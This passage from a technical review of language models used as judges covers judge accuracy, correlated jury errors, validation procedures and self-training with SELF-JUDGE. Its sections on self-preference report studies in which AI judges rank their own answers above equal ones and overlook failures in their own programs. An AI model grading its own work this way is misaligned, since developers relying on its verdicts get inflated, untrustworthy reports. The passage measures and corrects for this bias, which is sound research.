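Yang and colleagues mainly tested whether a newer or larger judge gives better verdicts. They used four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four releases of MiniMax M2. Three of their datasets contain pairs of answers. LLMBar has 419 pairs in which the worse answer is designed to look attractive, PandaLM has 894 on a broad range of tasks, and another 1,997 come from Chatbot Arena. In the fourth dataset, the judge grades 200 single answers to technical questions on a three-level scale.

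| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Single answers | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

Making the Qwen judge almost twenty times larger helped a lot on LLMBar, somewhat on Chatbot Arena and not at all on the other two datasets. Only two of the 18 steps from one model to the next in its family gave a gain that remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and both were from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. None of the MiniMax releases was reliably better than the one before it. The best result on Chatbot Arena was 74.2%. Because people disagree with each other, the highest achievable score there is somewhere between 66% and 78%.

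More accurate judges reversed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places, with a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and reversal rate across the eight judges. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts, while the MiniMax judges changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. MiniMax-M2.7, the most accurate judge on PandaLM, still changed 14.7%, so a developer has to ask in both orders even with a good judge.

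### Why more judges add less than expected

If three judges are each right on 80% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. But judges tend to fail on the same pairs. Yang and colleagues measured this with a correlation, ρ, between the errors of different votes on the same pair. At ρ = 0 the votes are independent, and at ρ = 1 they are identical.

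The model used to predict a jury's accuracy assumes that each pair has its own probability *q* of getting a correct vote. These probabilities follow a beta distribution whose average is the accuracy of a single vote. A large correlation ρ between votes on the same pair means that most pairs have a *q* near 0 or 1, so further votes mostly repeat the first. With 80% accuracy and a ρ of 0.7, the majority of three votes is right 80.5% of the time, a gain of half a percentage point. Three independent votes would have gained nearly ten points.

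In the experiments, one judge voted several times at a temperature of 0.7 to form a jury. On LLMBar, the correlation ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen judges and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax. Predictions that assumed independent votes missed the jury's real accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, while predictions that used the measured ρ missed by 0.8 and 0.4.

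Yang and colleagues also report that Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This is a poor example of wasted votes because the judge is wrong more often than right, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to 43%.

Juries of different models do better, but by less than their number suggests. Researchers often express this as an effective number of judges:

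$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\,\bar\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. However many judges join, $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed 1/$\bar\rho$. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to check product labels for online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt. That makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes, and adding a thousand more would not bring the total to 3. The panel was nevertheless more accurate than any of its members.

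*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges assigning labels such as "contradiction" were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if the judges were independent. For preference pairs, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) counts ten openly available models as 3.51 independent judges, so even when all ten agree, the evidence is only as strong as three or four independent verdicts.

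The evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different developers helps. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that family and prompt style did not generally explain the shared errors, and Yang and colleagues' mixed juries also fell short of what would be expected from independent judges. Earlier, *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled several large models on Korean and found only a minimal gain; the group still did worse than GPT-4o alone.

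A self-judge that votes several times is the least varied jury possible, since every vote comes from the same weights.

### Two answers by the same model

Most benchmarks pair answers that differ more than the ones a self-judge will compare. The benchmark answers often come from different models, and benchmark builders tend to keep pairs with a clear winner. When a model answers the same question twice, the two answers usually share a style, most of their facts and many of their mistakes.

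Under the Bradley-Terry formula, even a perfect judge agrees with people less often when two answers have closer scores. If one answer's score is 2 points higher, a person prefers it 88% of the time, so a judge that always picks the better answer matches 88% of people's choices. If the gap is 0.5, the same judge matches only 62%. Testing against known answers avoids this limit, but a pair can still be hard to judge if both answers follow the same reasoning until one makes a mistake on the last line.

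Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, tested something close to the self-judge's task. They collected 842 instructions, each with several requirements. An instruction might ask for advice about basil that is under 50 words, doesn't mention fertiliser and ends with a question. For each instruction, one of sixteen models wrote eight answers. People checked every requirement that a program could not. One answer counted as better than another only if it met every requirement that the other met and at least one more. Two further annotators then checked each comparison, and the team kept the 9,145 on which the annotators were unanimous.

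Wen and colleagues had the judges rank the answers using two methods. In one, the judge received a checklist of the requirements and decided which ones each answer met, and answers that met more ranked higher. In the other, the judge compared whole answers in pairs. The measure of success was Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Random ranking gives 0 and perfect ranking gives 1.

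| Judge | Checklist | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | n/a |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | n/a |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion parameters (trained as a judge) | n/a | 0.052 |

Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed with people on 84.1% of MT-Bench, was barely better than random when it compared two answers by the same model. Its tau of 0.054 means it put about 53% of pairs in the right order, if there were no ties. RM-R1 did no better, although it had the smallest solve-to-judge gap of the five models in Sun and colleagues' results. It may have learned little from its training comparisons about checking several requirements at once.

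The checklist helped every model tested with both methods. With a checklist, the judge doesn't have to work out what the instruction requires, and a fluent answer can't win on general impression. People had corrected the checklists, though, so a self-judge that wrote its own might gain less. The judges' main weakness was missing violations. Gemini-3-Pro's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.909 for identifying requirements that an answer met and 0.681 for identifying those it broke. People scored 0.923 and 0.744.

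Reasoning and repeated votes also helped. With the checklist, GLM-4.6 scored 0.422. The score fell to 0.284 without the model's built-in reasoning and rose to 0.484 with a majority vote over five judgements. Voting helped more here than it did for Yang and colleagues, perhaps because long reasoning varies more from one attempt to the next.

Judging was harder when a stronger model had written the answers. Wen and colleagues think such answers are better overall and differ less from one another. If they are right, a fixed judge will become less accurate as the policy improves.

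To check which benchmarks predict a judge's usefulness, researchers had fifteen judges pick the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions, and people assessed the winners. The judges' ranking on IF-RewardBench matched their success at this task more closely than their rankings on older benchmarks did. A developer should therefore give more weight to a judge's results on a few hundred pairs of answers from the policy than to a high score on other data.

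### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge that doesn't know the right answer has to rely on how convincing each response looks. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a benchmark of business and finance questions. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the work, people annotated 1,200 model responses, and judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving the judges good reference answers written by people greatly improved their agreement with the annotators.

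The judge in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) had the correct answer in its prompt, and its grades matched those of a human annotator on 98% to 100% of responses. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on a Polish qualifying exam in public procurement law. The models averaged under 40%, and a language model's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

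A self-judge cannot itself solve the requests where the policy most needs correction. When there are no reference answers, the test should report results separately for questions the model can and cannot solve.

### How many labels can a judge save?

Human labels are expensive, so developers would like to use a few of them to correct many verdicts. Suppose a judge prefers a new policy's answer to the old one's on 60% of 10,000 requests. People label 200 of those requests, and on these the judge prefers the new policy 5 percentage points more often than people do. Subtracting the difference gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

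Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction to its judgements can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in practice are smaller. This limit will often apply when a model judges its own answers.

If A and B are equally common in both labels and verdicts, and verdicts cost nothing, the largest possible saving in labels is kappa squared. At a kappa of 0.6 that is 36%, so an estimate that would need 385 labels without a judge needs about 246 with one. Saving half would take a kappa of 0.71, or 85% agreement. A developer still needs the full number of labels to measure the judge itself, because the saving applies only to measuring the policy.

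### A procedure for checking a self-judge

For a margin of error *m* at 95% confidence, the number of labelled pairs is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where *p* is the expected accuracy. With *p* at 0.8 and a margin of 4 points, this gives 385. Halving the margin to 2 points takes about 1,540. The same 385 pairs fix kappa to within about 0.08 if A and B are equally common.

1. Draw requests at random from those the policy will train on, and sample two answers to each from the current policy, at the temperature that training will use. Take one pair per request, because several pairs from the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If training will use only the best and worst of 16 answers, test some pairs chosen that way too.
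2. Get labels from a source independent of the judge. Use a program or answer key where one exists, and otherwise two people per pair, who see the answers in random order and don't see the verdicts. Let them call ties. If 15% of pairs end up tied, the developer needs to draw about 450 to have 385 left. Another language model is a poor substitute for people, since it may share the judge's errors.
3. Run the judge on every pair in both orders, using the exact template and the exact rule for reading verdicts that training will use. Repeat this three times without reusing stored replies, to separate noise from position bias.
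4. Report agreement and kappa on the same untied pairs, along with the number of ties and unusable replies. Add the reversal rate, how many reversals favoured the first position, and how often the two people agreed.
5. Pad some of the losing answers with harmless text and count how many of them now win.
6. Break the results down by kind of task.

Norman and colleagues recommend a similar list for judges in general, including results from at least two benchmarks, one for preferences and one for correctness. They also advise checking that position bias is below 0.10 before trusting a judge whose repeatability is above 0.95.

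The last step in the procedure usually needs more labels than developers expect. If 385 pairs are spread evenly over five kinds of task, each has 77, and the margin of error for each grows to 9 points. If a judge with 80% accuracy overall were at 90% on casual advice and 60% on mathematics, the breakdown would show it, but it could not reliably distinguish 80% from 75%. The developer has to collect a few hundred pairs for each kind of task that matters most.

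Comparing two versions of a judge takes fewer labels if both judge the same pairs, because only the pairs on which exactly one of them is right affect the result. Suppose that, out of 385 pairs, the new version is right on 40 that the old one got wrong, and wrong on 25 that the old one got right. The new version leads by 15 pairs, or 3.9 percentage points. The standard error is the square root of 65 (40 + 25), divided by 385, or 2.1 points. The lead is a little under two standard errors, so the developer should label more pairs before deciding that the new judge is better.

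## Whether a judge favours its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answer over an equally good answer by another model. A judge can be right on 80% of pairs and still make most of its mistakes in favour of its own answers. Self-preference is hard to measure because it is hard to establish that two answers are equally good. A strong model that picks its own answers over a weak model's 90% of the time may simply be right. A developer therefore needs separate evidence of which answer is better.

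### Recognising its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets. Each model was given its own summary beside one by another model or a person, in both orders. It was prompted to choose the better summary in one test and to identify its own in another.

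GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from those written by people, but not from those written by other models. All three models tested preferred their own summaries to those written by people.

The team detected self-preference between models without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's. Two judges that agreed about quality would give figures that add up to 100%, but these add up to 130%, so at least one judge favours its own summaries. In the study, the total was above 100% for every pair of models.

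The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, showed the same relationship.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices, which could explain the correlation. A more direct test, swapping the labels that named each summary's author, gave mixed results. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own on one dataset, but the swap had no clear effect on the other. Reversing the order of the summaries also changed 89% of Llama 2's preferences and 25% of GPT-4's.

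### Subtracting the quality of the answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed the DBG score to correct for answer quality. It is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which a panel of three other models picks that answer. For example, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, and the panel picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen's DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, because it picked its own answers less often than the panel did, even though it picked them more than half the time.

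The reasoning behind the score uses the Bradley-Terry formula. If δ is the real difference in quality between the judge's answer and the other one, and *b* is the judge's favour for itself, then

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big(\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big)$$

When the two answers are equally good and *b* is 0.5, the judge picks its own answer 62% of the time instead of 50%, a score of 12 points. If its answer is better by 3, the same *b* raises that rate only from 95.3% to 97.1%. Two judges that favour themselves equally can therefore get very different scores if one usually faces weaker opponents.

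The score also depends on the panel, which consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. People also judged 100 of the pairs, and the panel made the same choice as they did on 74.

Chen and colleagues found that small judges had much higher DBG scores than large ones. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. They concluded that larger models are less biased towards their own answers. But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones would also get a high score. If the panel picks a weak model's answers 8% of the time and the model chooses between answers at random, its DBG score is 42 points even though it doesn't prefer its own.

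### Comparing equally wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate favour for oneself from poor judging. They start by splitting a judge's bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = (1 - w)\,u - w\,(1 - v)$$

Here *w* is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer deserves to win. The judge gives its answer an average probability of *v* in those comparisons and *u* in the ones its answer deserves to lose. The first term is the probability that the judge wrongly gives its own answer, and the second is the probability that it wrongly withholds.

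Suppose a model deserves to win 60% of comparisons, and it gives itself a vote of 0.9 when it deserves to win and 0.4 when it doesn't. Its average vote for itself is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, which is 10 points too high. This bias is the 16 points of credit it gave itself but didn't earn (0.4 × 0.4) minus the 6 points it earned but didn't give itself (0.6 × 0.1). A judge can therefore have zero bias and still give itself unearned credit, if it withholds the same amount of earned credit.

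The next step is to find another model's answer that should also lose to the same opponent on the same question. If the judge gives that answer 36 points, then only 4 of the 40 points it gave its own losing answer come from favouring itself. It would give the other 36 to a losing answer whoever wrote it. Averaged over all comparisons, favouring itself accounts for 1.6 points (40% of 4).

Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and labels that Chen and colleagues released, so their results help explain why small judges had high scores. In the table, each Qwen2.5 judge compares losing answers with better ones from Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval.

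| Judge size | Vote for its own losing answers | Vote for other models' losing answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge split its votes almost evenly regardless of who had written the losing answer, so its high DBG score is weak evidence of self-preference. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but more of their mistakes favoured their own answers. This reverses the earlier conclusion about size, at least for this family of models.

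The paper applies the same control to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. The other two used tasks with checkable answers. One covered mathematics, general knowledge and code, and the other covered reading comprehension. The table gives the average over the judges for each task, in percentage points. "Excess" is a judge's vote for its own losing answers minus its vote for other models' losing answers.

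| Task | Vote for own losing answer | Excess | Judges with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 39.4 | 2.0 | 2 of 11: Qwen2.5 32B, 72B |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 49.1 | 6.9 | 7 of 11: Qwen2.5 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B; Llama 3.1 70B; Llama 3.3 70B |
| Code (MBPP+) | 32.7 | 4.4 | 7 of 11: Qwen2.5 7B, 14B, 72B; Llama 3.1 8B, 70B; Llama 3.3 70B; Gemma 2 27B |
| Open requests (AlpacaEval) | 38.4 | 6.6 | 5 of 8: Qwen2.5 7B, 14B, 32B; Llama 3.1 8B; Gemma 2 9B |
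| Translation | 32.2 | 4.8 | 3 of 3: Qwen2.5 7B; Llama 3.1 8B; Gemma 2 9B |
| Truthfulness | 35.0 | 11.0 | 3 of 3: the same three |
| Reading comprehension | 32.9 | −2.5 | 1 of 3: Llama 4 Scout |
| News summaries | 48.3 | −20.7 | 0 of 4 |

The paper's main finding is that this control reduces measured self-preference by an average of 89.6% across the judges and tasks in the table, excluding the news summaries. The abstract is worded as if 89.6% remained, but the results and conclusion make clear that this is the reduction. Some reductions exceed 100% because some judges gave other models' losing answers more credit than their own. Counting those as 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

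A significant excess remains in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task, whereas chance alone would produce about three. Qwen2.5 72B is the only judge with a significant excess on mathematics, general knowledge and code, at 20.0, 19.3 and 10.3 points, although the mathematics figure comes from only 20 examples.

The control works best when answers are either right or wrong. Two losing summaries may not be equally poor, which could explain the large negative figures for news. GPT-4's summaries were compared with those of models including DeepSeek-V3 and a 405-billion-parameter Llama, both newer than GPT-4. If these models' losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, GPT-4 was right to prefer them. Conversely, some of the excess for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge on open requests may reflect that its losing answers were better than other models'. However, Roytburg and colleagues found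 that the judges and the models they were matched with had similar overall win rates.

A stricter version of the test, covering mathematics, general knowledge and code, used only other models' answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's own. Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B still favoured their own answers by 7.9 to 13.5 points, with standard errors of about 2.5. Since the final answers were the same, the judges must have responded to something in the reasoning or the wording.

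Asking the judge to reason first did not reliably help. With reasoning, the excess for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points on mathematics and fell from 10.3 to −4.8 on general knowledge.

### Eight judges of medical answers

Most of the judges in that reproduction date from 2024 or earlier. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer models on 620 questions that US physicians had asked while treating patients. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled. The main measure compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges give that answer.

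In the table, rank 1 is best. The first two columns of figures are based on how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Rank from itself | Average rank from the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
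| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |
| Average | 3.4 | 4.7 | 1.22 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. A simple count of how often each judge preferred its own answer would be a misleading measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall. Qwen 3.8 27B put its own answer above only 18.8% of competitors, which was still slightly higher than where the other judges ranked it.

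This design answers the objection about quality. The positions in a ranking of eight answers average 4.5, so if each judge had ranked its own answer correctly, those ranks would also average 4.5, whichever answers were best. They averaged 3.4. Assuming each question has one correct ranking, the judges placed their own answers about 1.1 positions too high on average.

Random voting can't explain that average either, because a judge that ranked at random would put its own answer at 4.5 on average. Random voting might explain the Qwen results, since random mistakes tend to move a low-ranked answer towards the middle. But GPT-5.6 Terra's answers were already above the middle, and it moved them further up.

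The study does not fully answer the objection that Roytburg and colleagues raise, because the judge never sees another model's answer that has the same qualities and is equally flawed. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol values thorough lists of references and also tends to write them. It would rank its own answers highly, but it might rank another model's thorough list just as highly. The study also had no known answers to check against, and the physicians' review was unfinished when the paper appeared, so Sol might have been right about some answers that the other seven judges undervalued.

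Removing the list of grading criteria left the average difference almost unchanged, at 1.26 positions on a sample of 100 questions. In a second experiment, where the models acted as physicians in conversations with a simulated patient, the difference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

Marks and ranks gave different impressions of whether a judge favours its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them above 93.7% of competitors. A strict judge gives every answer low marks, so it can give its own answers low marks and still favour them in its ranking.

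### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Ansari and colleagues also repeated the test on 200 questions, labelling every answer with its author's name. The average difference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Hiding the names is therefore not enough to prevent self-preference, and the judges seem to respond mainly to something in the answers themselves.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements, such as an event or a setting, from a fixed list of 200, and repeat the task 30 times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so a judge couldn't recognise its own style. It could still have recognised its choices, because a simple classifier identified the model behind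 a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

Without labels, Kimi K2.6 marked its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', but most of the other judges also gave Kimi's selections high marks. After the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, judges favoured their own selections by an average of 0.18 points. That fell to 0.003 when the team also excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. Judges still varied considerably, so an average near zero doesn't mean that every judge was neutral.

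The team matched selections that a judge had marked about equally, then described each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Marks were 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, regardless of who had made the selection. Six of the ten judges both raised their marks for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

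The effect was smaller when the judges reviewed research proposals. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised the overall mark by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility mark by about 0.1.

The two studies may disagree about labels because they used different ones. A model may not connect the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, while "your own selection" is unambiguous. The medical judges also ranked eight answers side by side, while the other study's judges marked one selection at a time. A judgement template doesn't need to say who wrote an answer, and leaving that out avoids the problem.

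### When both answers come from the same model

These studies compare answers by different models, so what they imply for self-training is a matter of reasoning. In self-training, the policy usually writes both answers. Chen and colleagues treat a judge's score for an answer as its quality *Q* plus the judge's favour *b* for the author. With one author, the favour cancels:

$$(Q_A + b) - (Q_B + b) = Q_A - Q_B$$

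If the policy writes both basil answers and the advice to check the soil is better by 1, the judge prefers that advice with 73% probability, whether *b* is 0 or 5. Self-preference in the strict sense is therefore a smaller problem for self-training than its name suggests.

A mistaken belief doesn't cancel out when it changes the score of only one answer. If the judge shares the policy's belief that basil needs water every day, it might add 1.5 to the score of the daily-watering answer. The soil answer's lead then changes from 1 to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the probability of choosing it falls to 38%.

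Shared tastes work in the same way. If the policy tends to write confidently, its judge may also prefer the more confident of two answers. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that style matters. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same lively style, the DBG score of the base Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The rewriting may also have made the answers more equal in quality, which would lower the score of a judge that votes at random. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies preferences between families of models, cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behave like them, so judges that are not copies of the policy may also share its tastes.

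A judge's bias towards its own answers affects the comparison whenever the two answers have different authors. Some training sets pair the policy's answer with one written by a person or a stronger model. A self-judge's bias then always favours the policy's answer, which can teach the policy to ignore the better example. The bias would also inflate the reported win rate if a developer used the self-judge to compare the finished policy with a competitor, so that comparison needs a different judge.

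### Overlooking its own mistakes

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that judges overlook their own errors. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 coding problems and then judged whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. Running the programs gave the correct verdicts. For the tests a program had failed, the researchers counted how often the judge said it had passed, then divided the rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated models.

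| Judge | Correct verdicts | Ratio of overlooked failures, own to others' |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own program as in an unrelated model's. This ratio could mean 20% against 1%, or 2% against 0.1%, so it does not show how often GPT-5 made the mistake. The ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges.

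Part of GPT-5's ratio probably arises because its own failures are harder to notice. A strong programmer fails few tests, and those failures are likely to be subtle, while a weaker model's programs may contain obvious errors that any good judge would notice. However, Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty and for the quality of the judge, and they report that judges still favour themselves. Whatever the reason, if GPT-5 judges its own programs for self-training, it will overlook more failures than its 97% accuracy suggests, because that figure comes mostly from programs by other models.

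The team ran a similar test with instructions a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Most ratios were close to 1, and only two judges had ratios significantly above it. A judge can check for commas without sharing the reasoning that led to a mistake, which may explain the smaller effect. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias in this test but did not remove it.

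Roytburg and colleagues found that, on general-knowledge questions a judge had answered wrongly, it gave an average of 42% of its vote to another model's wrong answer and 49% to its own, each compared against a correct answer. Judges were therefore not much better than a coin toss on questions they had failed, even when another model had written the wrong answer. Six of the eleven judges gave their own wrong answer more than half of the vote.

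The solve-to-judge results for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics showed that failing a question does not always make a model worse at judging answers to it. That model may have relied on other clues, such as a visible arithmetic error.

A judge that solves the problem before comparing the answers may be more likely to repeat the policy's mistakes. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time and otherwise always makes the same error. If a self-judge solves the problem once and picks the answer that matches its own solution, it will also be right only 30% of the time when the pair contains one right and one wrong answer. On a question the policy gets right 90% of the time, the same judge will be right 90% of the time. Solving first can still raise average accuracy, as it did for Sun and colleagues, while making the judge worse than a coin toss on the questions where the policy most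 needs correction.

A developer can check whether a judge favours its own answers by sampling, say, ten answers to each question with a known correct answer and grouping the questions by how many samples are right. The judge then compares one right and one wrong answer from each question. If its accuracy drops below 50% on questions the policy usually gets wrong, it is favouring the policy's common mistakes. The developer can also run a judge from another model family on the same pairs. If both judges do equally badly, the questions may simply be hard, but if only the self-judge does badly, its errors probably match the policy's.

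## Training a model on its own verdicts

A model that can both answer and judge can supply its own training pairs. In SELF-JUDGE, Lee and colleagues start from the Llama 2 7B model that they had trained to do both, and run this loop:

1. Make two copies of the model. One is the policy, which training will change. The other stays frozen and serves as both the judge and the reference model for DPO.
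2. Take a request from the training set and sample two answers to it from the policy.
3. Have the frozen copy compare the answers in both orders, and average the probabilities it gives to each answer's letter. The answer with the higher average wins.
4. Apply the DPO loss to the pair and update the policy.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated policy.

Suppose the policy answers the basil question twice, once with the advice to check the soil and once with the advice to water every day. The frozen copy prefers the soil answer. Suppose also that earlier updates have raised the log-probability of the soil answer by 2 and lowered that of the daily-watering answer by 1. The policy is then 7.4 times as likely as the frozen copy to write the first answer, and 0.37 times as likely to write the second. With a β of 0.1, the gap and the loss are

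$$0.1 \times \big(2 - (-1)\big) = 0.3, \qquad L = -\log \sigma(0.3) = 0.55$$

The loss started at 0.69, so the policy has learned a little of this preference. If the frozen copy had picked daily watering instead, the update would have pushed the policy towards the worse advice, and nothing in the loop would have corrected the mistake.

Lee and colleagues made three passes over the requests in batches of 64. They used LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A developer who does the same could keep one copy of the model in memory and switch off the added weights for judging.

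### Results with fresh and fixed pairs

The table compares the loop with other methods on HH-Helpful, the dataset of people's choices between answers. GPT-4 judged all the results, comparing each method's answers with those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval and those of the SFT model on VicunaEval, a set of 80 questions.

| Method | AlpacaEval wins | VicunaEval wins | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
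| SFT only | 24.75% | 50.00% | 4.63 |
| DPO on the dataset's fixed pairs | 35.14% | 60.63% | 4.73 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 33.46% | 53.75% | 4.29 |
| SELF-JUDGE | 44.88% | 76.25% | 4.80 |

The lead over DPO is about four standard errors on AlpacaEval and about two on VicunaEval. The 0.07-point lead on MT-Bench, which also has 80 questions, means little.

Lee and colleagues then kept the starting model the same and changed only the source of the pairs. Fixed pairs gave 28.57% on AlpacaEval, pairs sampled and labelled in one large batch gave 32.03%, and fresh (on-policy) pairs gave 44.88%. This is their best evidence that fresh answers matter. But three passes over fixed data repeat the same pairs, while the on-policy run uses new ones each time, so part of the gain could come from having more distinct pairs.

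Learning to judge also seems to have made the model a worse starting point for DPO. With fixed pairs, DPO reached 35.14% from an ordinary SFT model but only 28.57% from the judge. The loop more than made up for the difference.

SELF-JUDGE's advantage over DPO on fixed data almost disappears on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. SELF-JUDGE won 80.75% of AlpacaEval comparisons and DPO won 80.25%, although SELF-JUDGE scored higher on MT-Bench (6.00 against 5.74). One possible reason is that four other models wrote UltraFeedback's answers. If many of those answers were better than anything the policy would write, it could learn more from the fixed pairs than from pairs of its own answers.

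When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure, using each finished policy as the next starting model, the win rate rose each time, but by smaller amounts. They also found that the model kept its ability to judge.

All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model. The team did no hyperparameter search, so a better-tuned reinforcement learning run might have closed some of the gap. They used GPT-4 as the evaluator on every benchmark. They ran no safety tests and warn that the method could produce inappropriate answers if developers don't add their own checks.

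### Why a verdict's probability makes a poor reward

SELF-JUDGE discards the judge's probability and keeps only the winner. In Lee and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, the reward for each new answer was instead the judge's probability that it beat the preferred answer from the dataset. The resulting policies won between 26.18% and 29.63% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 33.46% with a conventional reward model.

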